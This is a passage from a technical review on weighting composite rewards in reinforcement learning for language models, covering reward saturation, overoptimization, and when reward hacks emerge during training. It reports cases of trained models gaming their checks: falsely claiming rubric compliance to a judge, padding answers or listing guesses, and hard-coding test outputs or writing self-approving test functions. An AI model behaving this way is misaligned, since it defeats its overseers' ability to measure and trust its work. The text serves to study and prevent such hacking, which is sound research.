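
All of these figures describe the starting model. As it improves, some reward components stop varying within a group, and the others determine more of the advantage. At a success rate of one half, nearly every group of eight answers to a prompt has both right and wrong ones. At 95 percent, two groups in three have only right answers, and any brevity term alone determines the advantage in those groups. The objective has then in effect moved from correctness to brevity, even though the weight is the same.

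*ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss of variation in rewards while training a model to answer medical questions. A judge marked each answer on up to 12 criteria, and the reward was the average mark minus a penalty for excessive length. The share of groups in which all eight answers received the same reward rose from 2.80 percent in the first epoch to 7.73 percent in the third. By then, 85 percent of these ties were at the maximum reward. Counting ties on the starting model's outputs would have underestimated how common they were by the end of the run.

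The project also shows why a rising training reward is poor evidence that the weights are working. The average training reward reached about 0.78 to 0.80 with yes-or-no marks, and about 0.75 with marks of 1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content. Yet the model trained with the three-level marks averaged higher on medical benchmarks, 51.51 against 49.26. Zhu and colleagues suspect that yes-or-no marks encouraged long answers that mentioned many points, some of them false.

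The two training rewards aren't on the same scale, however, since the second scheme penalizes false statements more. Each result also comes from a single training run, and another comparison in the project suggests that runs may vary a lot. Zhu and colleagues used a second judge to break ties, which affected only 90 groups (about 0.6 percent). The average on three general benchmarks rose from 62.96 to 74.27. That is a surprisingly large effect for so few groups, and some of it may be chance.

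Ties across the whole group are the easiest change to notice, but often only some criteria saturate. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that easy criteria such as fluency saturate first, while fixed weights continue to reward them and harder criteria lag behind. Its method estimates how fully the current outputs satisfy each criterion, counting outputs with higher rewards more heavily. If P is that estimate, from 0 to 1, the method multiplies the criterion's weight by roughly (1 − P)² and rescales the weights to keep their total constant. Two criteria with equal weights and estimates of 0.9 and 0.5 would then have weights in the ratio 1 to 25.

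Huang and colleagues tested this on three models and six benchmarks. In all 18 comparisons, the better of their two versions beat the best of four baselines, which included equal weights and weights suggested by GPT-4o. The average lead ranged from 1.4 to 2.5 points. Choosing the better of two versions slightly favors their method, and one lead was only 0.24 points, but the results are consistent enough to suggest that fixed weights lower scores on tasks with many criteria.

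GDPO can make saturation worse because it magnifies rare failures. Suppose four of eight outputs are correct, seven have the right format, and the one in the wrong format is correct. With equal weights, that output's standardized scores are 1 for correctness and −2.65 for format, a total of −1.65. A wrong answer in the right format gets −1 for correctness and 0.38 for format, a total of −0.62. GDPO therefore scores the wrong answer higher, whereas the plain sum gives both outputs the same reward.

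*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by multiplying each component's weight by a power of its remaining headroom. Headroom is the gap between the component's batch average and its maximum, divided by its range. If 99 percent of outputs in a batch have the right format and half are correct, the simplest version multiplies the format weight by 0.01 and the correctness weight by 0.5. The correct answer in the example then ranks higher. In mathematics, the method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 benchmark comparisons, although each setting had only one training run. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that headroom doesn't always mean the model can improve. If a faulty checker rejects half of all good outputs, that component will keep a large weight indefinitely.

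When the weights adjust automatically in this way, a re-scoring test can only show their starting values. With fixed weights, a developer can roughly preview later training by sorting the stored prompts by success rate. The prompts that the starting model already answers correctly 95 percent of the time show which reward components still vary once nearly all answers are correct, and other prompts may come to resemble them during training. The developer can also recalculate the three kinds of figure every few hundred steps on outputs from the training run, which takes almost no extra compute because the trainer has already scored them.

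## Does training produce outputs that the sample lacks?

A re-scoring test covers only what the starting model writes, so its value depends on how much the outputs change during training. Researchers have measured that change since 2022, first with simulated judges and game-playing agents, and more recently by tracking individual faults across hundreds of language-model runs. In most language-model cases, training made a rare behaviour common. Several studies don't report how rare the behaviour was at the start, so it is hard to know whether a stored sample would have contained it.

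### Two early measurements

Human ratings cost too much to collect at every stage of training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as a stand-in for people. Its scores served as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, then optimized a language model against each small one. The small model's score kept rising, but the true reward rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the true reward well:

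$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\quad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method, and a larger β means an earlier and lower peak. The team chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

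Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak. Best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) and loses all its gain at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and loses all its gain at about 2.7 times that distance. In terms of KL divergence, the gain is gone at 4 times the peak's value for best-of-n and 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. If the formula holds, a reinforcement learning run at twice the peak's KL divergence still has 92 percent of its peak gain, so a modest overshoot does little harm.

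Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mostly to outputs unlike those the reward model had learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. Random errors in the reward would not explain the fall, because they show that ordinary independent noise would make the true reward rise more slowly than the measured one but never drop.

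One of their results supports re-scoring, though. Reward models with the same error on held-out stored comparisons were about equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size or amount of training data. The team calls this weak evidence.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) looked for sudden changes in behaviour. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulators (traffic, COVID-19 response, blood-sugar control and an Atari game) and varied the agents' abilities, mostly by changing the size of their neural networks. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those, it fell abruptly because the larger networks had found a different strategy. For example, with the traffic reward described earlier (average speed), small networks learned to merge with little disruption, and only the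 larger ones learned to block the on-ramp.

Their results are fairly encouraging for someone who only has to choose weights. Four of the nine rewards had the right components with the wrong weights, and Pan and colleagues list only one of these as harmful. The other five measured the wrong thing or measured it in too few places, and four of them were harmful. But nine cases are too few to establish a rule, and one of the weightings not listed as harmful did cause harm in a longer run. It gave too little weight to smooth movement in the Atari game, and the true reward rose and then declined.

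They also ran something close to a re-scoring test. They recorded 30 attempts by each agent at less than 1 percent of its training and calculated the correlation between the flawed reward and the true one. The correlation was clearly positive in most cases, yet reward hacking followed. It was still somewhat predictive, because there was no hacking with the pairs of rewards that had a very high correlation and the most hacking with those that had a negative one.

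### How the early results have held up

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. With GPT-4's judgments as the true reward, its error was about half that of a quadratic curve. A policy can therefore over-optimize even if training never scores its new outputs. The paper also tried correcting for length, a suspected cause, but over-optimization persisted and may have become worse.

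Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far a policy can usefully move when its reward model has learned from M comparisons. In a simplified model, they prove that the gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{K,\ \log M\}}$$

where K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K passes log M, moving further brings no benefit. A developer who wants to double the useful distance therefore needs about the square of the number of comparisons, such as a million instead of a thousand.

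Aouad and colleagues then varied M from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable true reward followed the predicted curve closely, although with the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990, against 0.992 for the predicted curve). They selected and tilted among 8,192 stored responses per prompt instead of training a policy, so the result is better evidence about the reward model than about training. It also applies only to learned components, because a rule that checks the format is not trained on comparisons.

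Later evidence on policy size is less alarming than Pan and colleagues' results. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the true reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Both policies were far less capable than current models, and the team warns that its curves may not hold once a model can deliberately manipulate its reward.

### Reward models that agree until training begins

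A composite reward often includes a learned reward model, and two such models can look identical on stored outputs. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models on the same data for each of three tasks. The 25 differed only in their random seeds, with five built from each of five base models that had been pretrained from different seeds. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest reward models averaged 71.4 percent accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

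The reward models gave different results once the team used them to choose outputs. More than half the time, two models with different pretraining selected different summaries as the best of 16. Each model also scored the outputs it selected much higher than the other models did. A developer comparing the 25 models by accuracy would have had almost no reason to prefer one, although training against different models would push a policy in different directions.

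Every 2,000 training steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt from the current policy and measured how similarly the reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training continued, especially with a weak KL penalty and between reward models with different pretraining.

Developers can use this as a warning sign, without human labels, by keeping a second reward model out of training and periodically applying it to the policy's outputs. If its ranking and the training reward's ranking increasingly disagree, at least one of them is probably wrong about the new outputs. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, because they can share a mistake. Even when the team averaged five reward models, summarizers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for quality wrote ones that were too long. *Theoretical Limits of Language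 Model Alignment* (2026) explains this mathematically. Averaging removes errors that differ between reward models but leaves the ones they have in common.

### Exploits that grew during training

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer science questions under a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a judge model checks. In one run, the starting model had first learned to imitate the answers of a larger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximize its score. During reinforcement learning, the trained model increasingly wrote that its answer satisfied the rubric, and the judge accepted these claims. One response to a request for a physics derivation received full marks even though it contained hardly any derivation but stated that it was complete, clearly labelled and at least 7,000 words long.

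By step 600, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2 percent of responses. The team then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, with instructions to ignore claims of compliance and quote supporting text.

| Scoring of the same 4,096 responses | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.830 |
| Regraded without credit for claims | 0.422 |
| Also without credit for quotations that failed a check | 0.404 |

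More than half the apparent quality therefore came from the judge's error. The error also weakened the training signal. In 41.2 percent of prompt groups, all eight responses received full marks on the rubric, so the rubric scores couldn't distinguish a real answer from a false claim.

Wang and colleagues do not state how common the claims were when reinforcement learning began. They suggest that the model may have picked them up while imitating the larger model, in which case some were present before reinforcement learning. A second run is consistent with this. It used the same reward but started from a model that had written its own answers and learned from the larger model's word-by-word probabilities for them. Only 1.7 percent of its responses were flagged at step 600, and regrading lowered its score from 0.894 to 0.889. The result depended on the starting model, so testing this reward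 on another model's outputs could easily have been misleading.

The problem persisted in another run without the instruction to maximize the score. The model learned to write outlines of answers, such as a bullet point with an instruction to provide a quantitative example, and the judge gave credit for these too. At step 896, regrading cut the mean score from 0.677 to 0.362.

A simpler reward failed in *MASKSEARCH* (Wu, Guan and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to answer questions with a search engine. Half of the reward was for format and half for the answer. The first version scored the answer by recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the model's answer. Extra words did not lower this score, and the model learned to pad its answers with irrelevant information.

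The team then added a length penalty, and the model switched to listing possible answers. The penalty formula helps explain why. The penalty starts only when an answer is more than eight times as long as the correct one, so if the correct answer has two words, the model can list eight two-word guesses without penalty. The penalty also stops growing at 0.8, so an answer of any length that includes all the right words keeps at least 0.2 of the answer score.

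Wu and colleagues finally replaced recall with a judge model that marks the answer right or wrong. The resulting policy scored 34.71 points higher than the recall version and 19.48 points higher than the version with the penalty. The evaluator was a Qwen model of the same size as the judge, which may favour the policy trained on that judge, but this alone is unlikely to explain such large differences.

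They don't report how often the starting model padded its answers. It wouldn't have needed to pad them often, because whenever answers vary in length, the longer ones are more likely to include the right words. A developer could have found both faults before training by adding a padded answer and a list of guesses to the stored outputs. To find the second fault, the developer would have had to guess how the model would react to the penalty.

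Sometimes the stored outputs would have been enough to reveal the problem. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes how several versions of ChatGPT came to mention goblins and gremlins constantly. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it scored outputs that mentioned such creatures higher than similar outputs that did not. Models trained with it learned to mention them, and the behavior spread when OpenAI fine-tuned later models on their outputs. OpenAI could have measured the preference on ordinary stored outputs, but only if someone had thought to compare those that mentioned the creatures with those that did not.

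### How rare a fault can be at the start

To find out whether a low starting rate gives any protection, an experimenter can plant a fault and count it from the first step. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a study by Jessica Li, did this with a composite reward:

$$R = (1 - w)\,R_{\text{visible}} + w\,R_{\text{hidden}}$$

The visible component measures how well the model follows its instructions. The hidden component, which the prompt does not mention, is 1 if the output contains a particular word and 0 otherwise. In one set of runs, a one-billion-parameter Llama model wrote stories about an ancient forest, with a different hidden word in each run.

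| Hidden word | Share of outputs before training | Steps until half the outputs contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

Rarer words took longer to spread, but all of them did. "Tuesday" had reached 47.7 percent when training stopped at step 100. The three lowest rates correspond to one, two and three outputs out of 640, so their order means little. Still, they show that a fault can take over within a short run even if a stored sample of several hundred outputs contains it once or not at all.

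The visible component also affected how quickly the hidden word spread. In a second set of runs, Prime Intellect kept "silver" as the hidden word and changed how the visible component scored the same prompts. "Silver" reached half of the outputs in 38 steps when the visible component was almost impossible to improve, in 47 when it was at its maximum from the start, and in 58 to 77 when the model could improve it gradually. A component that the model can still improve seems to delay the effect of a fault in another, much as a saturated component lets brevity decide the advantage.

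Adding a rule against the fault can therefore make the fault more common. In one run, the visible component also required the model to avoid the letter v, which rules out the hidden word, "silver". The rule excluded so many other words that the visible score stopped rising, and "silver" spread more than before.

None of these runs compared different positive values of w. A developer could do so in the same environment, where a run costs less than a dollar and takes under 30 minutes.

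### Predicting when a fault takes over

Deng and colleagues cite Li's result but reach a different conclusion about starting rates. Their simulator, SimHack, draws on 325 training runs with 33 recipes. In these runs, models wrote code for programming problems and received a reward of 0.5 if it compiled, plus 3 if it passed either the real tests or a weaker check that contained a loophole.

One loophole let the model write its own test function, which could approve anything. The other accepted code that passed only the examples shown in the prompt, so the model could hard-code their answers. A hack that compiled earned 3.5, the same as a correct solution. Any labelled sample that included hacks would have revealed these equal rewards, but not how soon hacks would dominate the outputs during training.

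The team defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled outputs are hacks. If a run never reaches that point, its last step counts as the onset. A higher starting rate did not always bring an earlier onset. The onset also moved when the team changed the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of outputs per problem, even with the same starting model.

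Sometimes the fault that spread during training was one of the less common ones in the starting outputs. With the second loophole, most of the early outputs that passed only the examples were ordinary failed attempts. Copied answers were much rarer at first but came to dominate.

SimHack works as follows:

1. For every problem, the starting model writes many outputs (1,024 for the first loophole). The simulator records the shares that are correct, hacks or neither, and converts the first two into log-odds relative to the third.
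2. It takes the problems that the planned recipe would use at the current step and draws as many outcomes for each as the recipe would.
3. It gives each outcome its reward and calculates an advantage within each problem, as GRPO does.
4. It updates the log-odds for all problems, including those not in the batch.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the end of the planned run and notes the onset. A hundred such simulations give a range of likely onsets.

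Leaving out some smoothing, the update in step 4 is

$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \eta_t\,(A_t \odot \Delta_t + b_t)$$

Δ is the change in log-odds since training began, η follows the learning rate, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A strengthens or weakens existing changes, while b adds new ones. Both depend on the advantages in the batch. The simulator learns this dependence from past runs by maximizing the probability of their recorded outcomes. A rewarded hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on others through b.

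In the test on eight recipes described earlier, SimHack predicted the onset with an average error of 11.3 percent, compared with 23.5 percent for five real runs of each recipe. Both averages are slightly too low. For the recipe with the lowest learning rate, each method had an error of exactly zero, probably because neither the real nor the simulated runs reached one half and all received the same final step. Without that recipe, the average errors rise to 12.9 and 26.9 percent. With only eight recipes, SimHack's rank correlation of 0.85 has a 95 percent interval from about 0.4 to 0.97.

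The predictions also helped choose a training recipe. The team designed several new orders for the problems and used SimHack to select four. In real training with these orders, hacking began 96.6 percent later on average than with four standard orders. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, made hacking begin earlier, perhaps because the hard problems at the end yield few correct solutions to compete with hacks. Sampling more outputs per problem could also make hacking begin earlier, since a larger sample is more likely to include a rare hack that training can reinforce.

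Li's findings and those of Deng and colleagues can both be right. Li compared words using the same model, task and recipe, and the rarer words took longer to spread. Deng and colleagues changed these conditions, and the effects were large enough to reverse that order. A developer comparing weightings usually keeps the model and recipe fixed, which is closer to Li's case. But a new weighting changes how strongly training rewards each behaviour, so it could also change the order in which behaviours spread.

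All 325 runs used the same two reward weights, 0.5 and 3. In principle, one could apply a new weighting at step 3, where it would change the advantages. The three categories would need to be split first, because they count long and short correct answers as the same outcome.

### Pilot runs and later checkpoints

Without a simulator, the most direct way to see the effect of a weighting is to train with it briefly. As a rough guide to the compute needed, an average run of Deng and colleagues' larger model, with four billion parameters, took 49 GPU-hours and 193 steps, with 256 outputs per step in the usual setting.

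| Test | Extra compute | Outputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Re-score the starting model's outputs | Scoring only | Those written before training |
| Train for 20 steps with each weighting | About 5 GPU-hours per weighting | The early effects of that weighting |
| Re-score one pilot's outputs under other weightings | Scoring only | Those that the pilot's own weighting encouraged |
| Check later checkpoints of the main run | Scoring, plus new labels | Those of the chosen weighting as it develops |
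| Train fully with each weighting | About 49 GPU-hours per weighting | All stages of training |

SimHack's ten reference runs used about 133 GPU-hours, less than three full runs of the larger model. That figure excludes measuring the starting rates, for which Deng and colleagues don't report the compute. The measurement took about a million outputs, roughly 20 times as many as an average run generates, although a smaller sample might be enough.

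A pilot run shows how quickly a fault is growing, which a stored sample can't. Suppose the share of outputs containing "copper" rose from 0.31 percent to one half over 45 steps, with its log-odds rising steadily. After 20 steps, the word would appear in 3.9 percent of outputs, and a rise from two outputs to about 25 in a sample of 640 would be a clear warning. On the same assumption of a steady rise in log-odds, "Tuesday" would have gone only from one output to about four, which could easily be chance. Many recipes also raise the learning rate gradually at first, over ten steps in Deng and colleagues' runs, so a very short pilot does much of its training at a reduced learning rate.

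Small pilots may be more useful than the grid-game experiments suggested, since SimHack transferred findings from a 0.6-billion-parameter model to one several times larger. A single pilot is still weak evidence about timing, because even the median of five full runs was often far from the median of another five.

Re-scoring a pilot's outputs adds new material to the stored sample with almost no extra work, but the material is one-sided. A pilot with a low brevity weight won't produce the very short answers that a high weight would encourage. Developers who can run only two pilots should probably run them at the extremes of the range they are considering. If the pilot with the highest brevity weight collapses into blank replies, as in the earlier example, developers can add those missing outputs to the sample.

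When a developer repeats the test during the main run, the main expense is a new set of labels from outside the reward, which can't be skipped. In Wang and colleagues' first run, the original judge alone would have shown a score of 0.83 and no sign of a problem. A single early check would also have passed the computer-use judge, which was too strict at first and too lenient 75 steps later.

Distance from the starting model needs no labels, but it is an unreliable warning because an agent can also change a lot by improving. Pan and colleagues tested this approach by comparing each agent's actions with those of a trusted one. Each of their three detectors performed close to chance, or worse, on at least one task.

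A check at a later checkpoint comes too late to choose between weightings, but it can still limit the damage. The developer can stop, return to an earlier checkpoint, or correct the reward and continue. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of the last option for a learned reward model. If training covers a total distance d and the developer updates the reward model at k evenly spaced points, counting the start, their formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain in true reward of

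$$\beta\, d \log k$$

Each doubling of k adds the same amount, so going from one reward model to two helps as much as going from four to eight. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same after each update, but the researchers did not test this.

### When the outputs change little

Short training runs change the outputs least. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A run that reaches 10 nats after 1,000 steps would therefore have reached only about 0.1 nats after 100.

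A measured KL divergence also limits how common a fault can have become. If a behaviour starts at rate p and ends at rate q, the divergence K must satisfy

$$q \log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p} \;\le\; K$$

The table gives the highest possible q.

| Rate before training | K = 0.1 nats | K = 1 nat | K = 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% | 22% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |

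These are worst cases, in which all of the policy's KL divergence comes from producing the fault more often. At 0.1 nats, the starting model's outputs are a good guide to nearly everything the trained model writes, but at 10 nats they guarantee very little, even about a behaviour that would probably appear only once in a sample of a million outputs.

A strong KL penalty keeps K small, and Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models agreed more closely when the penalty was strong. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like early stopping, since the true reward at any given KL divergence was about the same with or without it. A very small penalty does little. Wang and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, as did Deng and colleagues in their default setting, yet exploits spread in both projects.

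Some rewards are also hard to exploit. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, built to study how hacking emerges. Reinforcement learning produced less hacking than the researchers expected. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they trained tend not to carry a hack over from one problem to another. Deng and colleagues trained models from the same family and saw hacks become dominant, but in each of their environments a single loophole worked on every problem. If that explains the difference, a developer should worry most about a flaw that raises the reward on every prompt, such as a badly chosen weight on brevity or format.
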